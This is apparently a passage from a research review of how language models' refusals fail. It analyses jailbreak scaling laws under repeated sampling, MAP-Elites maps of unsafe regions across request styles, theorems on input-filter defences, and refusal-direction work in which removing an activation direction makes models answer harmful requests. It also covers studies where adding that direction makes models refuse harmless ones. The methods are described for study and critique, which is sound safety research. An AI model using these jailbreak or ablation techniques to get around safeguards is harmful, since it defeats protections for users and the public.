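The barrier model implies that $E$ follows a bell curve to a good approximation. Success rates are then roughly log-normal, and nearly impossible prompts are rarer than under a power law. The prompts that still haven't succeeded after $N$ tries are mainly those with $E$ above $\ln N$. Their share shrinks by a larger factor with each further step into the tail of the bell curve, so the exponent keeps growing with $N$.

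**A crossover to exponential decline.** Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that the surviving share after $k$ answers is approximately

$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

where $e^{-\mu}$ is the highest chance of a safe answer that any prompt approaches. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is 0 and a power law remains. If even the safest prompts have a 1% chance of a harmful answer, $\mu$ is about 0.01 and the exponential factor dominates after a few hundred answers.

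They derive this from a simplified model based on spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In this model, possible answers cluster in basins, some of which are labelled unsafe, and an attack shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. A weak attack barely affects some prompts, while a strong one makes every prompt at least slightly unsafe. In their experiments, the decline roughly followed a power law for unmodified prompts and gained an exponential part when they added adversarial text. The exponential part was large for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but for a stronger OpenAI model the decline stayed close to a power law even under attack.

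### Which data separate the accounts

Curves that agree over the first 100 perturbations can differ widely after that, so Biroli fitted three curves to the first 100 and compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000. Each entry below is the typical factor by which the predicted surviving share was wrong, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta | Power law |
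|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The barrier model did best in every row. It also did better than the beta model when Biroli fitted both to half the prompts and tested them on the other half, and when the prompts came from a different test set.

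On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000, whereas a power law would have kept it constant. With the fitted values, the barrier model predicts that 37% of prompts are still refused after 100 tries and 0.4% after 10,000, or between one and two of the 400 prompts. A power law that continued from 100 tries with the exponent 0.49 would leave about 16 after 10,000, and the actual number was four. The barrier model is closer, although it somewhat overstates how quickly the last refusals disappear.

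Deciding between the barrier model and the crossover is harder. Any finite set of prompts eventually gives an exponential decline, because only the hardest prompt remains and its chance of survival falls exponentially. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Granite judge, the exponential decline began after roughly 100 tries. When Biroli repeated the calculation with random subsets of the prompts, larger subsets followed the barrier model's curve for longer before departing from it, as expected if the crossover came from the size of the test set.

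The judge's errors can also create a crossover. On the 20 hardest prompts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the judge, Granite, wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers. At that rate, even a prompt that the model always refused would count as a success after about 70 tries on average. In the formula from Halder and colleagues, that error alone would give a $\mu$ of about 0.014.

None of this refutes their account, because Biroli tested random perturbations, whereas their strongest crossovers came from adversarial text. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating their attacks with more and more prompts and checking the answers to the hardest ones by hand. If $\mu$ stays above zero, the attack has removed the safest prompts, but if it shrinks towards zero, the crossover came from the test set.

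### What the barrier heights can't show

The fitted barriers can't be used to rank models by safety. For each safety-trained model, Biroli adjusted the noise until the median success rate was between 1% and 5%. That choice alone puts a typical effective barrier between 3.0 and 4.6. In the experiment with six noise levels, doubling the lowest level cut the mean barrier of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 6.8 to about 3. Llama's lower barrier in the table could therefore be due only to relatively stronger noise.

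The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are an exception because both had the same noise level. The mean barrier was 0.72 in the pretrained version and 4.40 in the Instruct version, and the typical rate fell from 49% to 1.2%. Much of what this further training changed survives random noise of this size.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model contains anything like a physical barrier. When each perturbation gets only one answer, as in the run of 10,000, the predictions depend on how $q$ varies across prompts and not on how $p$ varies across perturbations of one prompt. The comparison with the beta model therefore compares two distributions of difficulty. Any other mechanism that made success rates log-normal would have fit equally well.

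The sampling temperature provides a more specific test. Biroli predicted success rates at four new temperatures from data at $T = 1$, and the errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than when the whole barrier, including $\alpha$, was divided by $T$. This supports splitting the barrier in two. But software divides the scores of next tokens by $T$ before sampling one. If a single early token decided between refusing and answering, and the score for refusing were higher by $\Delta$, the chance of answering would be roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$. This has the same form as $e^{-\eta/T}$ but doesn't require a landscape of barriers.

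The fit can't confirm the model's assumption of an extremely rugged landscape, where each perturbation has a barrier unrelated to the others. In high dimensions, two independent noise draws are almost always at right angles, so the two noisy copies are further from each other than from the original prompt, and their barriers could be unrelated even on a smooth landscape. The experiment with small shifts suggests that the landscape is fairly smooth nearby, since the success rate rose steadily as the shift in the chosen direction grew from one to four standard deviations. Measuring the correlation length would require a walk of many small steps in random directions.

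## Maps of where models comply across styles of request

Rewordings and random noise only test what happens close to a chosen prompt, so they can't show whether a model also fails on requests written in a very different style. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, looked for such failures by spreading thousands of prompts over a grid of styles and recording the worst answer in each cell.

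### How the search fills the grid

The grid has two axes, each running from 0 to 1. Query indirection runs from a direct request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one, and authority framing runs from no claimed authority to a claim to be an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scores every prompt on both axes. Each axis has 25 levels, so the grid has 625 cells, each 0.04 wide.

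The search algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It is a quality-diversity method that looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. This is useful for safety testing because a search that only maximises harm can keep selecting the same kind of attack, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Rainbow Teaming had already applied MAP-Elites to language models in 2024, according to *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026).

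Munshi and colleagues started with 100 prompts covering ten categories of harm. In each of 15,000 rounds, the algorithm picked a filled cell at random, changed its prompt, sent the new version to the tested model and scored the answer. The new prompt replaced the one in its cell if it scored higher.

Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each answer in all ten categories. The score, called alignment deviation, is the rating in the worst category. A cell counts as unsafe if its score is above 0.5, and a connected group of unsafe cells is an "attraction basin", or compliance region.

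### Three shapes

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Unsafe cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Unsafe share of filled cells | 93.9% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Average score | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues describe Llama's map as a single huge basin, cut only by narrow channels at certain levels of authority. The map for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is a mosaic of safe and unsafe cells. They take this to mean that small changes can flip the model between the two. GPT-5-Mini's map is a plateau with no unsafe cells.

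They later tested five more models, each in three runs of 3,000 queries. The last column below shows the average number of unsafe cells divided by the average number of filled cells.

| Model | Share of grid filled | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9% | 146 | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3% | 128 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 95 | 65% |
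| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2% | 85 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.6% | 71 | 61% |

The maps can differ a lot from run to run. Llama 4 Maverick's filled share averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

Twenty-eight cells were unsafe for all five models, and Munshi and colleagues conclude that some failures are universal. If each model's unsafe cells were scattered at random over the whole grid, we would expect fewer than one such cell. But all the searches used a model-based scorer to place their prompts, so they probably filled many of the same cells. If they had filled the same 116 cells for every model, which is the average for Haiku 3.5, about 19 would be unsafe for all five by chance. Much of the overlap may therefore come from where the prompts landed rather than from what the models have in common. The published counts also don't add up. They list 193 cells as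 unsafe for at least one model and 296 as unsafe for none, which leaves 136 of the 625 unaccounted for.

### One bad answer colours a whole cell

A cell counts as unsafe if even one prompt in it gets a harmful answer, no matter how many others the model refuses. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) builds its archive the same way, keeping the prompt with the highest toxicity for each kind of attack. This is a sensible rule for collecting failures, but it exaggerates how broad they are.

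We can estimate by how much with the same formula as for Heverin's rewordings. A cell with $m$ prompts, each with a chance $q$ of getting a harmful answer, turns unsafe with probability $1 - (1-q)^m$. The Llama search tried about 15,100 prompts and filled 394 cells, or 38 prompts per cell if they were spread evenly. A success rate of only 7% would make 93.9% of the cells unsafe. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 67 prompts per cell, a rate of 1.5% would make 64.3% of them unsafe. The unsafe cells would also be scattered at random, so the map would look like a mosaic. The true rates may be much higher, especially for Llama, but we can't determine them from the maps.

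The share of filled cells that are unsafe also depends on the search. Munshi and colleagues ran other attack methods on the same grid with the same number of queries. One of them, PAIR, has a language model revise its prompts repeatedly. On GPT-OSS-20B it filled 395 cells, of which 18.5% were unsafe, compared with 64.3% for MAP-Elites. (The row for another method, GCG, must contain a mistake, because it lists 173 unsafe cells on Llama but a coverage that amounts to 45 cells.)

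Some of the empty cells may be safe. The settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which suggests that a prompt could enter an empty cell only if the answer was at least slightly harmful. That would explain why random prompts filled 33 cells on Llama but only five on GPT-OSS-20B, even though a prompt's position doesn't depend on the model that answers it. The unsafe share of all 625 cells is 59.2% for Llama and 23.4% for GPT-OSS-20B.

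### Neighbours on the grid may have little in common

The axes measure how indirect a request is and how much authority it claims, but not its topic. Neighboring cells may therefore hold a request about fraud and one about self-harm, and a change from safe to unsafe between them doesn't show how the model responds to small edits. The mosaic on GPT-OSS-20B could come from differences between topics, which were large in Larsen's tests, so it is weak evidence of ruggedness.

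The same problem affects Llama's plateau. If the model reliably refused requests in nine categories of harm but often failed on the tenth, the search could fill nearly every cell with prompts from the tenth. The map would look like one huge basin even though the model was safe in most categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* avoids this by giving each combination of attack style and risk category its own cell.

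The position scores are another source of error, because a language model probably cannot distinguish 25 levels of claimed authority. If it places a prompt one cell away from where it belongs, a harmful answer can mark the wrong cell as unsafe, and no number of refusals in that cell will reverse this. Scoring errors therefore tend to make basins wider.

They may also create the horizontal bands in all three maps, which Munshi and colleagues attribute to thresholds at which a model recognises authority. The scorer may tend to give round numbers, such as multiples of 0.05. On a grid with 25 equal rows, multiples of 0.05 never fall in the rows that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. Llama's three channels are at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, right beside the last three of those rows. The 12 shared cells that Munshi and colleagues list also all fit multiples of 0.05.

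The scorer can't have used such steps every time, because they would allow at most 441 filled cells and GPT-5-Mini's map has 452. But a strong preference for round numbers would still leave some rows nearly empty, and a contour plot could turn those rows into bands. Having people place a few hundred of the prompts on the axes would help settle this. Another option is to drop the axes and group prompts by their text, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* does.

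### The ceiling at 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's scores look odd because the highest is exactly 0.50 and the average is just below that, at 0.47. Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a hard limit on the model's misbehaviour, with moderate refusals everywhere, but the way they calculated the score is a more likely explanation.

Each judge gives a vote, safe or unsafe, and a confidence for every category. Munshi and colleagues don't print the formula that combines them, but their settings list a weight of 0.5 for "vote vs. probability mean". The obvious formula for one category is

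$$0.5\,v + 0.5\,c$$

where $v$ is the share of judges that vote unsafe and $c$ is their average confidence. If neither judge votes unsafe, the score can't exceed 0.50. If the confidence refers to the judge's own verdict, an answer that both judges are 94% sure is safe gets a score of 0.47. The score would then go up as the judges became more certain that the answer was harmless.

All the attack methods tried on GPT-5-Mini peaked at exactly 0.50, and so did GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, so the ceiling seems to come from the score rather than the model. However, some of GPT-OSS-20B's scores are near 0, which is hard to explain unless the judges used the confidence scale inconsistently.

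The two judges could also produce a score of 0.50 by disagreeing, with one rating an answer completely unsafe and the other rating it completely safe, which would be much less reassuring about GPT-5-Mini. But Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, used GPT-4.1 as the only judge in a new set of runs and again found a peak of exactly 0.50 for this model, which can't have come from disagreement between judges.

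If the first explanation is right, the absence of unsafe cells is a real finding, because neither judge voted unsafe on any answer, but the differences between scores below 0.50 mean very little. When Bhatt and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30 for GPT-5-Mini, seven of the 14 filled cells counted as unsafe, but those cells may just hold the answers that were judged safe with the most confidence.

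GPT-5-Mini also rewrote the prompts for every MAP-Elites run, including the one that tested GPT-5-Mini. A model with safety training may soften a harmful request when rewriting it, so this test may have been easier than it looks.

### Whether input filters can remove the regions

Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous input defence can remove the basins. An input defence is a wrapper $D$ that rewrites or filters a prompt before the model sees it. It is continuous if similar prompts are still similar after $D$ is applied.

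The argument starts from a theorem that Bhatt and colleagues proved and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Suppose the harm score $f$ and the defence are both continuous, the space of prompts is in one piece, and the defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Safe prompts can have scores as close as we like to the threshold $\tau$, so the defence must also leave unchanged some prompt $z$ whose score is exactly $\tau$. A continuous defence therefore can't leave all safe prompts unchanged and also make every output strictly safe.

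The theorem guarantees only one prompt at the threshold. To say something about a region, the argument needs limits on how quickly things change. Let $L$ be the most that the score can change per unit of distance, and let $K$ be the most that the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts. A prompt $x$ at distance $d$ from $z$ ends up at most $Kd$ from $z$, so its score after the defence satisfies

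$$f(D(x)) \geq \tau - LKd$$

The right-hand side is at most $\tau$, so the inequality can't show that any prompt stays unsafe, only that some prompts can't become very safe. It also gets weaker with distance from the safe set, so it is least informative deep inside a basin. Munshi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that deep failure regions are the ones a defence can't erase.

With their own constants, the bound says almost nothing. They use $L = 6.75$ and $K$ of at least 13, so $LK$ is at least 87.75. With $\tau = 0.5$, the right-hand side reaches 0 at a distance of

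$$\frac{0.5}{87.75} \approx 0.006$$

No score is below 0, so beyond that distance the inequality holds for any defence. A cell is 0.04 wide, about seven times that distance.

Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger result that does show some prompts staying unsafe. It applies where

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell(K+1)d$$

Here $\ell$ is the steepness of the score along the path on which the defence moves a prompt. If the score is equally steep in every direction, no prompt meets this condition, as they acknowledge. A prompt can meet it only if the harm rises steeply in one direction and the defence moves the prompt in a flatter one.

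For Llama, they estimate a slope of about 5 at the boundary and $\ell \approx 1$, and assume a defence with $K = 1$. The slope is then above the required minimum of 2. But with $K = 13$, as in the defences that Munshi and colleagues tested, it would have to exceed 14, so the result would apply to those defences only if $\ell$ were below about 0.36.

Bhatt and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo add little support for the theorem. The main test used a "defence" that leaves every prompt unchanged, so all 66 unsafe cells stayed unsafe. Another test used a smooth defence designed to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction of greatest improvement. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe under it, and they did. They also simulated defences that move each unsafe cell towards a safe one. With a reach of one cell, 55 cells stayed unsafe, compared with 29 for a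 reach of three and none for a reach of eight. This doesn't contradict the theorem because these defences are discontinuous.

Real filters are often discontinuous too. A classifier may block one prompt and pass a nearly identical one, and Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover such classifiers. It also doesn't cover safety training, output filters or human review.

It is also unclear whether the score is continuous. The steepest slope in the GPT-3.5 map was 23.63 per unit of distance. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a slope that steep is only possible between neighbouring cells, and two neighbours must have differed by almost the whole scale. As Bhatt and colleagues note, one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of points. No map of this kind can therefore show that the real surface is continuous.

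Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama's 370 unsafe cells.

| Defence | Cells still unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 283 | 76.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 259 | 70.0% |
| Constitutional defence | 101 | 27.3% |

They see this as confirmation that the basins persist. In the first two rows, weak defences do leave most of the map unsafe. But the third defence removed nearly three-quarters of the unsafe cells, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the basins are "invariant". Some of the missing cells simply had no prompt in them after the defence, so we can't count them all as safe. But one harmful answer was enough to keep a cell unsafe, so the defence may have stopped most of the prompts in the remaining unsafe cells too.

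### What a map can find

Local tests cannot provide some of this evidence. Heverin's rewordings stayed close to prompts that the model had refused, so they could not have revealed a failure in a distant style. The map of Llama-3-8B shows failures at almost every combination of indirectness and authority that the search reached. Retraining the model on one style of request would probably leave it failing on many others, whatever the success rate in each cell.

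The worst-case rule also makes a negative result strong, because a single answer scoring above 0.5 makes its cell unsafe. None of GPT-5-Mini's roughly 15,100 answers, spread across 452 cells of the grid, scored that high. If the answers were independent, they would rule out failure rates above 0.02% for prompts of this kind, compared with about 1.5% for a flat pool of 200 rewordings. They aren't fully independent, since each prompt descends from an earlier one, but the search was also designed to raise the score.

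The same kind of search could measure breadth. The algorithm already scores every answer but keeps only the worst in each cell. Keeping every scored answer, along with the topic of each request, would give an estimate of the failure rate in each cell. This would distinguish a cell where one prompt in 40 succeeds from one where 39 in 40 do.

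## The refusal direction inside the model

Rewordings and maps show where a model stops refusing, but not why it refuses one wording and answers another. Researchers who run an open-weight model can look for the reason in its activations. In many models, one number computed from the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses, and it can help explain why refusal is broad around some prompts and thin around others.

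### Averaging and subtracting

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers. At every token, each layer adds its results to a running list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues recorded these activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. If $\mu_H$ is the harmful average and $\mu_N$ the harmless one, the refusal direction is

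$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives $r$ a length of 1. A prompt $x$ with activations $h(x)$ then has the projection

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot r$$

which measures how far the prompt lies along the refusal direction.

For example, suppose each prompt had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 5) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so $r$ is (0.8, −0.6). A new prompt at (4, 3) has a projection of 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. The two averages have projections of 2.8 and −2.2, so the new prompt is on the harmful side, but closer to the midpoint than the average harmful prompt is.

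### Removing and adding the direction

To test whether the projection influences refusal or only predicts it, researchers change it while the model is running. They either remove the direction, by setting the projection to zero and leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, or add a multiple of $r$. Arditi and colleagues reported that, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

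Later studies have repeated the removal test on other prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) computed a direction from prompts in ten widely used languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in those languages from 85.6% to nearly zero on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Refusal fell to below 15% on the other two models, from 94.5% on Gemma-2-9B-it and 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 68% to 20%, and concluded that the direction is much the same whatever task the harmful request involves.

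The direction also captures differences other than refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them, and subtracting averages can't separate these differences. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of removing the direction on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. They then searched for a direction that would control refusal while disturbing other answers as little as possible, and removing that one lowered the score only to 56.7. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, so that harm is present on both sides of the subtraction.

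### From a direction to a margin

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a study of safety across languages, treat refusal as a threshold decision. The model refuses when $s(x)$ is above some value $\tau$, so each prompt has a margin

$$m(x) = s(x) - \tau$$

An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ changes a refusal into an answer when it lowers the projection by at least the margin, that is, when $s(x) - s(x') \geq m(x)$.

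The refusal boundary looks irregular across prompts because the number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it changes the projection onto the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses when the projection is above 2, and the request to read a partner's messages has a projection of 5. A few misspellings might lower the projection by 0.4, while changing "without them knowing" to "without telling them" might lower it by 3.4. Both edits are small, but only the second brings the projection below 2.

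Weinberger's artificial landscapes give an idea of how large this effect can be. If each of a prompt's 20 words contributes independently to the projection, replacing one word per step gives an autocorrelation of 0.95. By the arcsine law, a threshold at the mean then cuts the correlation length from 19.5 steps for the projection to 4.4 for the labels. But words also change each other's meaning. If each contribution also depends on nine other words, replacing one word redraws about half the contributions, and even the projection has a correlation length of just 1.4 steps, though the boundary in activation space is still perfectly flat.

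Differences in margin could also explain why the escapes in Heverin's tests clustered on a minority of prompts. Suppose each rewording shifts the projection by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shifts and the prompts' margins are both normally distributed. The shifts also include the randomness in sampling each answer. To match GPT-4.1's results, an escape rate of 5.3% with no escapes on 68% of prompts, the average margin would have to be about $2.6\sigma$, with a standard deviation of $1.3\sigma$ between prompts. A prompt with an average margin would escape refusal in about 0.5% of rewordings, and a prompt with half that margin in about 9%. The projections of two rewordings of the same prompt would have a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for their labels. These values show only that the margin model can fit the data, because outside researchers can't read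 GPT-4.1's activations to test it directly.

### The projection under rewording

Few studies have measured how the projection changes when someone rewords a request, and none seems to have tracked it across a series of paraphrases. *Furina* (2026) found that in two Llama models, more heavily rewritten prompts aligned less with the refusal direction.

One reason may be that the model's harm signals depend partly on individual words. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to respond to specific tokens. When adversarial prompts obscured a harmful verb, Gemma's harm features weakened, and its refusal features weakened even more.

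Xu and colleagues compared harmful claims with versions that first pose the claim as a question and then affirm it. Both versions commit the user to the same claim, but their activations remained separate at the layer the researchers studied. In 13 cases where the model refused only the plain statement, they copied the activations from that statement at the last 21 shared token positions into the run on the other version. The model then refused 12 of the 13. This shows that the difference in outcome depends on the activations at those positions, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction was responsible, because the swap replaced everything there.

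### Cones and additional directions

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea of a single direction. Their search found whole cones of directions, where a cone is the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of $n$ basis directions $b_i$ at right angles to each other, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Every direction in a refusal cone should pass both tests, so that adding it causes refusals and removing it prevents them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models kept more of their effectiveness in high-dimensional cones than smaller ones did.

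A single threshold on the projection onto one direction, $w$, could produce much of this pattern. If $w$ runs through the middle of an $n$-dimensional cone, each basis direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $w$. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) If a prompt's activations inside the cone lie along $w$, removing one basis direction leaves $1 - 1/n$ of the projection, which is 50% in two dimensions and 80% in five. The basis directions would therefore pass the removal test less often as the cone gained dimensions, even though the model used only one direction.

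Their second experiment is better evidence for several mechanisms. Removing one direction can weaken another later in the network, even when the two are at right angles, so they looked for directions where removing one barely changes the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the one before. Removing four or more together from Gemma 2 2B had a greater effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Refusal in that model seems to draw on several signals, although these could still add up to one total that triggers refusal above one threshold.

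Text can influence at least one of these signals. When Wollschläger and colleagues optimised extra text to suppress the first independent direction, the model answered 36% of the harmful prompts.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also argues that the decision has many dimensions. In a test where a model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts, the best difference-in-means direction distinguished refusals from answers with an AUC of 0.727. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen answer.) A logistic probe reached 0.85, but it also projects the activations onto a single direction. Its higher score therefore shows that a better single direction exists, but doesn't show that the model needs more than one.

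*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) used a nonlinear method and got a more complicated result. It fitted a curved function that separates harmful from harmless activations, then took the directions along which this function changes fastest. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer after these directions were removed.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Nonlinear, 1 direction | Nonlinear, 3 | Nonlinear, 5 |
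|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that one direction is not enough for larger models. That holds for the two largest Qwen3 models tested, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Arditi and colleagues succeeded with much larger models. The Qwen3 models also write out their reasoning before answering, which may give them more chances to refuse. Even five directions had little effect on the 14B model, so its refusals probably depend on something the method didn't cover.

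It is also unclear whether the extra directions represent refusal. Removing random directions from the 8B and 14B models had no effect, so the extra ones aren't arbitrary. But when Winninger added them to the 8B model's activations on harmless prompts, only the first clearly caused refusals. The second caused a few before the output turned into nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth did almost nothing.

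### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as a missing detail or a request for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and false refusals. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

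Cosines of this size are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the two categories then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two categories with nothing special in common would therefore have about the same cosine as a typical pair in the study.

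Adding the directions gives better evidence that they share something. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. On Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. They describe this as a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of everything. The directions did differ in the style of refusal they produced. One led to statements that the model isn't human, another to brief expressions of confusion, and others to moral judgements.

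Much of the similarity comes from steering at almost full strength, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Weaker effects were less uniform. On Llama, a direction built from sparse-autoencoder features for crime requests raised correct refusals only from 50% to 59%, but raised false refusals from 50% to 98%.

The removal test distinguishes the directions more clearly. The table gives the share of refusals that became answers when a direction was removed, using prompts pooled across categories.

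| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category's direction | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| A direction from all categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The margin model offers a simple reason why addition carries over between categories and removal often doesn't. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding one moves the projection on the other by half as much. Doubling the strength of the addition compensates for this, but removal has no strength setting to increase. If a prompt's activations lie along its own category's direction, removing the other direction takes away only $0.5^2$, or 25%, of its projection. An average of eleven directions, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them, and removing it takes away 55%. Many prompts could have margins large enough that the model still refuses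 after a 25% loss but not after a 55% loss.

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so these results don't contradict Arditi and colleagues as much as the paper's title suggests. The Gemma figures are also puzzling. Joad and colleagues write that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but removing it changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the pooled prompts. Aziz and colleagues, however, eliminated most of the same model's refusals by removing one direction.

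Joad and colleagues found a small core of sparse autoencoder features shared across the categories, plus many others that appear in only one or a few. This could explain how the directions can be different but related. The mix may depend on training, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that more varied refusal openings can make removing a direction less effective.

### Recognising harm and refusing

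The difference-in-means method compares harmful prompts that a model mostly refuses with harmless ones that it mostly answers, so it can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the entire prompt, which includes markers that chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to other harmful prompts. At the end of the whole prompt, they were closer to the harmless prompts that it answered. Harmless prompts that it refused showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seems to detect harm at the first position and determine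 whether to refuse by the second. On Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to the team's slides.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test where the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a direction that promotes negative words would also produce "No". The results for harmful requests are more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly" for these, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No",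 meaning that the request is harmless, whereas a direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

A reader commenting on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, producing refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

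Adding the harm direction also changes some answers in newer models. In a similar test, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reversed 33% of replies on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in late layers, and that the structure is similar in five model families. A low cosine at one pair of positions therefore doesn't mean that the two signals are unrelated.

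*Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the components that carry out refusal and then amplified the harm signal by up to 20 times. The model still didn't refuse, which is consistent with recognising harm leading to refusal only through those components.

Any claim that a model recognises harm depends on how well the test rules out surface clues. The forum report *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* warns that a probe can score well by detecting vocabulary or sentence structure. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for this with harmful and harmless XSTest prompts matched so closely that a probe using only surface features scored near chance (AUC 0.54). A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations scored 1.00, so at least on those prompts, the model represents more than suspicious words.

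### Requests in low-resource languages

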